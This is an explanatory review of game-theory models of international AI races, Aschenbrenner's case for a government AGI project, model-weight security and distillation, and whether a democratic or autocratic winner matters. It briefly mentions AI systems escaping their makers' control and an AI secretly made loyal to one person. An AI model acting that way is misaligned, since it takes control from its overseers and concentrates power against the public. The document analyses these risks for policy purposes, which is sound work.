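In the 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once, and then the race is over. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing over many rounds, so either can hold back until it understands the technology better.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every round it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It also decides whether to deploy the technology, and in what version. The most powerful version it can manage carries the highest risk of disaster because the state understands it least. A version one level down is safer but less likely to win. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster. Below level 3, an attempt may win the race, cause a disaster, or fail harmlessly and let the race continue. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity, and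 both states get −1 if there is a disaster.

In an invented example, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and research is so slow that somebody will almost certainly end the race before either learns more. Both can deploy the level-1 version, and each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of ending the race. The leader understands this version well, so only 2 of those 40 points are disasters. For the laggard, 20 are. (The leader's level-2 version is too risky to be worth using.)

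If only the leader deploys, the race ends in disaster 2 times in 40, or 5 per cent of the time. If both deploy, each ends the race half the time, and the risk is halfway between 5 and 50 per cent, which is 27.5 per cent. The laggard's choice depends on enmity:

- At *e* = 0.6, staying out gives it −0.05 − 0.95 × 0.6 = −0.62, and deploying gives it −0.275 − 0.475 × 0.6 = −0.56. It deploys.
- At *e* = 0.3, staying out gives it about −0.34 and deploying about −0.42. It stays out.

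If the laggard catches up, both states are at level 2, both understand the level-1 version well, and the risk is 5 per cent. At the higher enmity, closing the gap makes the race much safer.

Stafford and colleagues prove that this pattern holds when the cautious version carries little risk, the powerful version carries moderate risk, and research is either slow enough or fast enough. When the product of enmity and the effectiveness of the laggard's technology is above a certain threshold, a gap is more dangerous than a tie. Below that threshold, a tie is more dangerous, because a laggard with poor technology or little to fear from losing stays out until it catches up. If the product is very low, neither state deploys anything until it is safe.

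In this model, the most dangerous rival is a hostile state that is behind, but not so far behind that it gives up. A closer race can be less dangerous because a state that catches up with the leader has also learned how to do the same work more safely. In the 2013 model, a team that draws level can win only by dropping precautions.

The model also implies that small improvements in safety can make a disaster more likely. In one of the paper's illustrations, enmity is 0.3. If the most powerful version causes a disaster less than about 17 per cent of the time, both states use it at every stage. Above 17 per cent the laggard can hold back, and above about 20 per cent the leader can wait too. Research that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall chance of a disaster, because both states would then use the most powerful version. This is more of a worry between rivals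 on fairly good terms than between bitter enemies, who may use the riskiest version anyway. It complicates Bostrom's hope that rivals would share ideas about safety.

### How much luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, stay closer to the 2013 model. Two states draw capabilities, choose a safety level *s* and receive payoffs just as the 2013 teams do. But the state with the better performance (capability minus safety) no longer wins for certain. If it leads by *d*, its chance of winning is

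1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, the winner is a matter of pure luck. As *m* grows, luck matters less, and the model turns into the 2013 one.

The effect is easiest to see when two states are equally capable and both know it. If one lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4. Taking the win from its rival is worth *se*, as in the 2013 model, so the expected gain is *mεse*/4. The state would have won half the time anyway, so the expected loss is *ε*/2. These are equal when

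*s* = 2/(*me*),

or the states choose complete safety if that is more than 1. The table uses an enmity of 0.5.

| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.2 | Disaster risk between equals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 20% |
| 10 | 88% | 60% |
| 20 | 98% | 80% |
| No luck, as in 2013 | 100% | 100% |

When capabilities are public, the danger in this model is still greatest when the rivals are equally capable. But how great it is depends heavily on how much luck matters, and if luck matters enough, two equal rivals take every precaution.

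Luck also changes the result about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with the 2013 paper that states are at least as safe knowing nobody's capability as knowing only their own. Making all capabilities public has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to cut precautions, while states that discover they are close cut them. In the paper's main illustration, where enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below. When *m* is 6, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time.

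The order changes because states that know they are equally matched quickly restore their precautions as luck matters more and cutting corners becomes less likely to win the race. A weak state that cannot observe its rival assumes it is behind and keeps taking risks for longer. The 2013 warning about information therefore applies best to hostile states near the end of a race, when everyone knows what remains to be done. Early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, openness may be safer than secrecy.

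Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Honest figures might have prevented the rush. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without starting a race with its rivals, who did not know how far behind they were. The cases fit the model but do not test it, because the researchers picked them as illustrations.

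Two extensions matter particularly for states. In the 2013 model only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster, but a losing government may also be running dangerous tests. If winner and loser contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 1, states that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose half the safety level they would if only the winner could cause a disaster. Each state's precautions slow only that state, but some of the benefit goes to its rival. States may also differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to mind more, but a democracy facing a careless autocracy takes fewer precautions than it would against another democracy.

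### When disaster is worse than defeat

In the 2013 model, a disaster is at worst as bad as a bitter enemy's victory. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow a disaster to be far worse. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause, which here means going slowly enough to remove the risk of losing control of their AI. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose *C* if the winner loses control.

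The paper's formulas give three cases when the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. If it is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, they are in a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on how much they trust each other.

A gap between the states changes this. If one state has a lead that would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, and *C* is 2, the leader pauses in any case. The laggard races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The risk of disaster is then 15 per cent of 38 per cent, or about 6 per cent. Between equals, the same *C* gives a risk of zero if they trust each other and 15 per cent if they do not, so a close race can be safer or more dangerous than an unequal one.

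Root, whose model lets states sabotage each other, likewise reports that adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and proliferation could make cooperation possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues the opposite, that a bigger disaster does nothing to stop a race already under way. In the simplest version of the argument, the first AGI causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, whoever deploys it. The catastrophe costs everyone *D*, and a safe win is worth *V*. A state that deploys first expects (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*, and a state that comes second expects −*pD*. The difference is (1 − *p*)*V*, which doesn't depend on *D*, so a larger *D* gives neither state a reason to wait.

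Abraham and colleagues had found that restraint could be stable if the shared cost was higher than the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, because the countries in their model choose before the race begins. If a government's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, either because its own project was the dangerous one or because its rival will slow down too, a large enough *D* will stop it from deploying. The algebra works only if the rival will deploy whatever the government does, and just as dangerously. That is a strong assumption, though a frightened government might well make it.

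Tan proposes two remedies: making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, and an agreement to share the winner's gains. A court could try to hold a company liable, but not a great power, so only the agreement remains when the players are great powers.

### Leaks, inspections and a treaty that runs out of time

Information looks more useful once states can make agreements. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The leading state shares some of its knowledge, and the lagging state gives up one kind of technology in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the states is neither too small nor too large.

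*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds leaks and inspections. In its model, a follower is six months behind a leader and progresses both through its own research and by absorbing the leader's knowledge. Absorbed knowledge provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but that contribution falls to zero as the gap closes. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Halving the leakage, for example through better security, would give the leader almost three more months.

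This is only a rough stand-in for espionage, because knowledge leaks gradually here, whereas a thief gets an AI model's weights all at once. Katzke and Futerman (2025) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that such thefts could threaten an American lead even with strict security.

In Gan's example, the two states agree to pause. Each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A state that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the race resumes and it gets 1.0. If the probability of being caught is *q*, a state that cheats gets 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, which falls to 2.5 when *q* is about 32 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would miss it two times out of three.

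Inspectors have to detect a secret project before the cheating state catches up, which gets harder as the pause goes on. Both states keep installing chips, so a project that starts later runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year in, and 5.7 months if it started two years in. Inspections therefore have to become faster and more expensive, and after about 19 months they cost more than the states gain from the agreement. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months. If they cost twice as much, it cannot start.

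A close race causes trouble here because neither state has time to respond if the other cheats, rather than because close rivals drop their precautions, as in earlier models. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for inspectors to deter it at the original price. More information helps, since both states would race without inspections. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), mentions a similar result for companies. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms find it harder to keep to a slow pace when their capabilities are hidden.

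Gan also considers how a government's rules for its own labs affect the risk of catastrophe when a foreign rival is racing. One rule slows development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. If the leading country were alone, this would cut its chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. With a rival, it raises the worldwide chance from 80 to 97 per cent, because the leader slows down late, when its systems are most dangerous, and the rival catches up with equally dangerous systems. A regulator who looked only at domestic labs could therefore easily choose a rule that makes the world less safe. Another rule, which fixes the shares of computing power at 5 per cent for capability research and 25 per cent for safety throughout, lowers the worldwide chance to 41 per cent.

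### What the models cannot show

The models are useful for finding out which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but none of these percentages is a forecast. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, and nobody has measured it for AI. Gan had no evidence for how much governments value survival or control, and chose illustrative numbers. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

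The results depend a good deal on what counts as winning. Gan's treaty is based on the assumption that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader, even temporarily. But in the same simulation, the leader still reaches the final milestone first if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays paused for the full 36 months, so cheating gains the follower nothing if only the finish counts. The results also depend on whether the winner can end the danger from the loser's project. After a two-year pause by both states, the worldwide chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent if the winner can do this and 79 per cent if it cannot.

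Other models have no finish line. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety immediately loses security, so both end up doing as little safety work as they can. This result follows almost directly from the definition, which leaves out the harm an unsafe system would do to the country that built it.

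All of these models also treat a state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues list this among their model's limitations, noting that an American president faces an election every four years and may sacrifice long-term interests to win it. The labs in Gan's model follow whatever rule their government sets, and cannot lobby against it or hide what they are doing.

Modeling each country as a single decision-maker can mislead, as the launch of Sputnik in 1957 shows. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the launch as an example of public information starting a race. In their account, the United States had underestimated Soviet progress and sped up when the satellite revealed how close the two countries were. If Dafoe is right that the alarm came from the public and not from intelligence officials, the launch gave new information to voters rather than the government, and a model with one decision-maker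 per country can't represent that difference.

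## 2024: the case for and against a government-run American project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, forecast that the United States would soon merge its leading AI labs into a government-controlled project, becoming the single player that the formal models assume. According to Fortune (2025), the 165-page essay made the former OpenAI researcher known well beyond AI safety circles almost immediately. He also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he has a financial stake in the boom he predicts.

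His argument has four steps:

1. *AGI is close.* Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI's models went from roughly a preschooler's ability to that of a bright high-school student. Aschenbrenner extended the trend and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".
2. *Superintelligence follows quickly and decides wars.* AI systems doing AI research would make a decade's progress in a year. A lead of a few months could then settle a military conflict.
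3. *The labs cannot keep their work from China.* Start-ups are no match for a determined intelligence service, so China could take the model weights and the methods behind them.
4. *The government therefore takes charge.* It provides the security, commands the new weapons and decides when to slow down for safety.

Aschenbrenner presents the last step mainly as a forecast. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he gives approximate dates.

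| Period | What Aschenbrenner expected |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving |
| 2026–27 | Frightened officials ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| Late 2026–28 | The government project begins |
| 2028–29 | An intelligence explosion is under way |
| By 2030 | Superintelligence exists |

He thought a frightening demonstration might force the decision, for instance an AI system that helped a novice make a biological weapon or hacked critical infrastructure by itself. The discovery of Chinese spies in American labs could have the same effect.

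Aschenbrenner's main precedents are the Manhattan Project and Covid-19. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to warn him about an atomic bomb, but a full-scale programme began only in December 1941. In March 2020 the country shut down within weeks, and Congress approved spending worth more than 10 per cent of national output. Both cases show that a slow government can suddenly move fast. But in the pandemic the government mostly paid drug companies to make vaccines and left the companies in private hands, so Covid is weak evidence for a merger of the AI labs.

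Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the 2027 date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. A later date would weaken the case for a crash programme, and Aschenbrenner allows that ordinary regulation might be enough if AI develops more slowly. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, reports that President Trump announced a new agency called AI Force in mid-September 2026, after industry leaders spoke of a need to slow AI development. The timing fits Aschenbrenner's forecast, but announcing an agency is much less than merging the labs.

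### A lead that a rival can copy

The third step connects the race between labs to the race between countries. Suppose an American lab is ten months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and wants to spend six of them checking that its model is safe. It would still finish four months ahead. But if spies copy the weights on the day the checks begin and China continues without checks, the American lab could end up six months behind.

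Someone who steals a model avoids nearly all the cost of building it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, while producing about 750 words with such a model cost less than half a cent. But a country with a fifth of its rival's computing power could run only a fifth as many copies. That would matter a good deal in an intelligence explosion, because the copies would be doing the research.

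In the 2013 race model, when all teams' capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, so a theft that closed the gap would leave the leader with no reason to take any.

Competition between labs discourages security as well as safety work. Strong protection slows researchers down, so a lab that adopts it alone may fall behind its American competitors, while a theft would harm the whole country. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, attributes this explanation to a former OpenAI researcher. He guessed that the company's leaders knew about the danger but thought they would lose the race if they improved security and face at most a light penalty from the government if they didn't. He was speculating about their motives, but the incentive is real, and it gives the government a reason to act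 even if every lab is well run.

### How hard the weights are to guard

RAND consulted more than 30 specialists and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from tricking an employee into revealing a password to sending in soldiers. One tool is a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker complete remote control of a device. A lab that blocks one route may still be open to another, so the study describes five levels of security, each including the measures from the levels below it.

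| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Two independent layers of security, few people with access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Four layers, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
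| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight layers, weights stored on a completely isolated network |

RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The specialists disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a great power.

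The researcher Lisa Thiergart estimated in her talk *Security* that most frontier labs were between security levels 2 and 3, with some perhaps starting on level 4. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for the highest level, appeared only in May 2026. If Thiergart is right, the labs were well short of the security they would need against a determined Chinese operation.

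A lab that guarded its model's weights could still lose the design. The weights take up terabytes, so a lab can limit how quickly anyone copies them out. The design is much smaller, many employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it. A rival with enough chips could use a stolen design to train a similar model.

### What is known about theft and copying

Harris and Harris wrote that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Unnamed insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights, and one researcher repeated a joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab. The report, however, identifies no stolen model. The public cases it cites include a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms and a Chinese hacking group that sent phishing emails to OpenAI's staff. These cases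 leave little doubt that China spies on AI companies, but they do not show that it has a frontier lab's weights.

The 2026 evidence of copying is much stronger than the evidence of theft. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. They used resellers called "transfer stations" to get round regional restrictions, and trained their own models on the answers. Moonshot AI, for instance, used material from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3.

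Distillation of this kind gives a rival an imitation of the model rather than the model itself, which it would get by stealing the weights. The agencies describe the Chinese firms as trying to close a gap with the American frontier, so the copying had evidently not closed it. Companies did the copying, and the advisory says only that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. But the results may not stay with companies. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) covers allegations that China was using distillation for military AI.

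In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a line quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). By late 2026 China had plainly obtained a great deal, but the documented route was distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, using access that the labs offered to customers. Better security against theft would not have prevented this, because a lab that sells access to a model also sells the outputs needed to distill it. A secret government project with no customers could stop distillation, but it would lose the revenue that pays for much of the research.

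Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Harris and Harris argue that American agencies do not spy on American companies but Chinese agencies can, so Beijing might know more about OpenAI's latest work than Washington does. An American lab's lead is therefore not yet a lead for the American government, and it might benefit the Chinese government first.

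### The Commission's Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to AGI and acquiring it. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved. The Commission advises Congress and cannot create a programme itself.

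Despite the name, the recommendation resembles a very large government procurement programme more than Aschenbrenner's project. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give supplies for AI a "DX" rating, which puts orders ahead of others under the priority system that the Defense Production Act supports. The companies would remain private, and the recommendation doesn't require them to merge.

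The recommendation also does not mention protecting model weights or keeping control of the result, two of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for involving the government. Its definition of AGI ranges from systems "as good as" people to systems that surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. Because the definition is so broad, Congress would find it hard to tell when the programme had succeeded.

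In February 2025, Axios (2025) reported broad support in both parties for beating China and little interest in regulating AI. That mood favours subsidies over government control.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied to the enthusiasts in December 2024 with *The Manhattan Trap*. They took two beliefs that anyone in favour of a race must hold, and tried to show that the same beliefs make racing self-defeating:

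- The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and weapons that can defeat a nuclear deterrent.
- States are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care above all about their own survival.

They argue that China would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence and might use force to stop it. Tight security could make an attack more likely, because China may see no other way to protect itself if it cannot steal the work. But if China can steal the work, it keeps up and the United States gains little by racing.

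Katzke and Futerman see three possible ways to avoid this danger but doubt all of them. China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size would be hard to conceal. Or China might expect to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

The dilemma is a strong objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, though it leaves out some possibilities. A government might want a head start on a rival it expects to join the race later. Imperfect security could leave China only a few months behind and hopeful enough of catching up not to attack. Aschenbrenner also proposes that countries that give up their own superintelligence projects, including non-democracies, be offered a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to attack them. China might accept,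 but only if it trusted a promise it could no longer enforce once the United States had won.

If AI does leap ahead suddenly, the risk of losing control also rises. A system that can defeat great powers would be catastrophic if it escaped its makers, and rapid progress would leave them little time to work out how to control it. Aschenbrenner wants to spend part of the American lead on safety. But a lead long enough for this would also alarm China, so the project would have to hide how far ahead it was.

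The last danger is that whoever controlled the project would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States as well as over China. Aschenbrenner's safeguards are the constitution, the courts and officers who refuse illegal orders. Yet in a footnote about private labs, he warns that a chief executive could stage a coup without his employees' help, because AI would already have replaced most of them. Whoever controlled a government project could do the same if AI had taken over its work.

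### How much trust restraint would need

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, while one that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, about 11 per cent. This supports their view that even inspections that are far from perfect could prevent a race.

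Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. If it stops, it puts the chance that China will build superintelligence at 20 per cent, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. To stop, it would have to be more than 90 per cent confident that China would hold back.

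The gap between 11 and 90 per cent comes from different assumptions about how dangerous racing is. A government that expects to finish first if it races, regards every disaster as equally bad and has no preference among safe outcomes should hold back when its confidence that its rival will do the same exceeds its own chance of avoiding disaster in a race. If, for example, it has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding war, a 90 per cent chance of keeping control and an 80 per cent chance of remaining a democracy, its chance of avoiding all three disasters is about 58 per cent (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8). It would therefore need to be more than 58 per cent confident that China will hold back. For 11 per cent to be enough, it would have to expect racing to end in disaster eight times out of nine.

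A government concerned only with the state's survival might not count the loss of democracy at all, especially if its leaders expected to be in control. In the example, the confidence it needs then rises to 72 per cent. Katzke and Futerman are right that restraint can be rational without certainty about a rival. But fairly weak inspections would be enough only for a government that already thinks racing is nearly hopeless, and most advocates of an American project do not think that.

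### One Western project or several

People who want the United States to stay ahead can still doubt that it should have only one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, compares how having one project or several would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

Merging the labs would end much of the racing among them, although teams inside the project might still compete. In the 2013 model's no-information case, merging five American projects into one, with a single Chinese project as the rival, lowers the risk of disaster unless enmity at least triples. But labs can also compete to look responsible, for instance by exposing faults in one another's systems, and a merger would end that too.

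The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the labs pooled their chips, they might extend the American lead and have more time to pause. But China might merge its own labs in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop for safety.

It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a more attractive target. A large enough project could also employ more people and use more buildings than the separate labs would have, and each person or building is a possible way in. Harris and Harris, who favour preparing for a national project, point out that American data centres depend on Chinese components, some of which China could use for spying or sabotage.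 Those components would still be there if the data centres came under new management.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. If the project had no competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice that somebody had secretly made the AI loyal to himself. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else weaker by comparison.

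Rules could reduce these dangers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes, among other things, that a board set firm limits on the authority of AI systems that do research, with closer oversight as the research speeds up. Forethought worries that a project with enormous power could ignore its rules, whereas a company that ignores its customers loses them to a competitor. This argument is persuasive as long as several labs stay closely matched. If one pulls far ahead in an intelligence explosion, the others may no longer be able to check it, and power will be concentrated even without a merger.

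A later Forethought piece, *An international project to develop AGI*, leans towards a project run by several countries as the best feasible arrangement, but leaves open whether it would be better than well-regulated private development.

### Control without a merger

Aschenbrenner argues that the need for security alone makes a government project necessary. RAND's findings support a weaker conclusion, that labs will probably need the government's help. Private companies run nuclear power plants under government security rules, and a later RAND report draws on the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries to describe how such rules could work for AI. The rules would need a capable lead agency, clear requirements, inspections and penalties. If they applied to every lab, none would lose ground to an American competitor by protecting its weights.

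Such rules could be part of a soft nationalization, in which the government gradually takes more control of the labs as its security concerns grow. It might begin by requiring reports on large training runs and later require permission for them. It could station officials inside the labs, as it stations inspectors at nuclear plants, or demand seats on their boards. In 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives without buying out all the shareholders.

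This path is more likely than a full takeover, for practical reasons. The Manhattan Project built a new industry from almost nothing, while several of today's AI developers belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion. Their AI work is integrated with search engines, cloud services and other products, so separating it would be slow and provoke lawsuits. American officials also tend to credit competition for the country's lead, so they would hesitate to end it.

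Aschenbrenner's forecast is closer to this than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. He did not expect the army to employ the researchers, and thought the government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing. But he also expected a merger, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site and working under one chain of command.

Whether the government would go that far depends largely on how much warning it gets. Step-by-step control suits a danger that grows over several years, because officials can see whether one measure works before trying the next. If an intelligence explosion gave officials only a few months, they might have to choose between leaving the labs in charge and taking the labs over immediately.

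## 2024 to 2026: whether it matters if a democracy or an autocracy wins

Aschenbrenner and most others who want an American project believe that a superintelligence under Washington's control would be much less dangerous than one under Beijing's. People feared that one man might become a dictator when the race was between DeepMind and OpenAI, but in a race between states they fear that an autocracy will win.

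### A dictatorship that never ends

The fear of permanent dictatorship is older than the race between labs. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter for a book about global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He quoted the passage on Econlib (2008), an economics site.

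While drafting the chapter, he wrote on Econlib (2005) that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they had not lasted very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power there in 1991. China began to move towards a market economy after Mao died. Both regimes had to compete with richer, freer countries. A world government would have no such competitors, and if AI chose and watched its officials, a change of ruler might not alter it.

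Caplan also warned that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes could help bring about totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat. His warning applies to any winner that promises to keep the world safe, including a democracy.

### Altman and Amodei on the winner's politics

In 2015 Altman wanted "someone other than Google" to build AI first. By July 2024 he was warning about authoritarian governments. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) quotes at length from his Washington Post article, in which he wrote that there was "no third option" besides a future where the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits and one where authoritarian governments use it to "cement and expand their power".

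In an extract in OODA Loop (2024), Altman predicted that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would build new cyberweapons, tightly control AI's benefits to health and education, and force foreign companies to share their users' data. He wanted an American-led coalition with better security, many more data centres and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and an international body to set norms.

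Much of this would also help OpenAI, which needs data centres and foreign customers. In March 2025 the company used the same contrast to ask for lighter regulation. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the White House that American AI had to prevail over "autocratic, authoritarian AI" built by the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that American states' AI laws were giving China an advantage, counted 781 bills proposed that year, and asked for federal protection from such laws. His principles for "democratic AI" were free competition, freedom for developers and users, and preventing governments from using AI to amass power or threaten other countries, none of which requires voters to decide anything about AI.

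In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and noted that propaganda and surveillance help autocrats. He therefore proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, expand its AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Isolated opponents would eventually do better by giving up the competition. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the lead.

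In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that an autocracy with powerful AI would be worse than any before it. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Armed drones would remove that limit, and there could be enough of them to follow every citizen. AI could also read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government, and personal AI companions could slowly change their users' opinions.

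Amodei fears the Chinese Communist Party most, because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth. He admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one.

He also worries about a race that nobody wins. If several powers had equally strong AI, none could conquer the others, but each autocracy could still repress its own people and be very hard to overthrow. To prevent this, a democracy that finished first would also have to stop autocracies from using AI against their own citizens, which takes a much larger advantage than a lead of a few months.

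### How much risk a victory is worth

The argument for racing on behalf of democracy has three premises:

- The winner can make its political order permanent, or at least very hard to overturn.
- A democracy would use this power better than an autocracy.
- Racing makes it more likely that a democracy wins.

Even if all this is true, racing can still be a mistake, because it raises the risk of a disaster that leaves no winner. How much extra risk a government should accept depends on how bad a rival's victory would be, which is represented by the enmity *e* in the 2013 race model.

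Let a safe victory for democracy be worth 1, a disaster 0, and a safe victory for autocracy 1 − *e*. If *d* is the risk of disaster and *p* is democracy's chance of winning when there is no disaster, the expected value is

(1 − *d*)(1 − *e*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose that at a careful pace the risk of disaster is 10 per cent and democracy's chance of winning is 60 per cent. Racing would raise that chance to 80 per cent and the risk of disaster to *d*. If an autocracy's win is worth half as much as a democracy's (*e* = 0.5), the careful pace is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and racing is worth 0.9 × (1 − *d*). These are equal when *d* is 20 per cent. A government with these beliefs should accept up to 10 percentage points more risk of disaster in return for a 20-point increase in democracy's chance of winning.

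| Enmity *e* | Highest disaster risk worth accepting | Extra risk compared with the careful pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.8% | 1.8 points |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 4.7 points |
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 10.0 points |
| 1 | 32.5% | 22.5 points |
| 2 | 70.0% | 60.0 points |

Someone with an enmity of 2 considers a permanent dictatorship worse than the disaster itself. Armstrong and colleagues left enmities this high out of the 2013 model, but some people do see totalitarianism this way, and they should accept enormous risks to prevent it. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to be merely unpleasant should accept hardly any risk.

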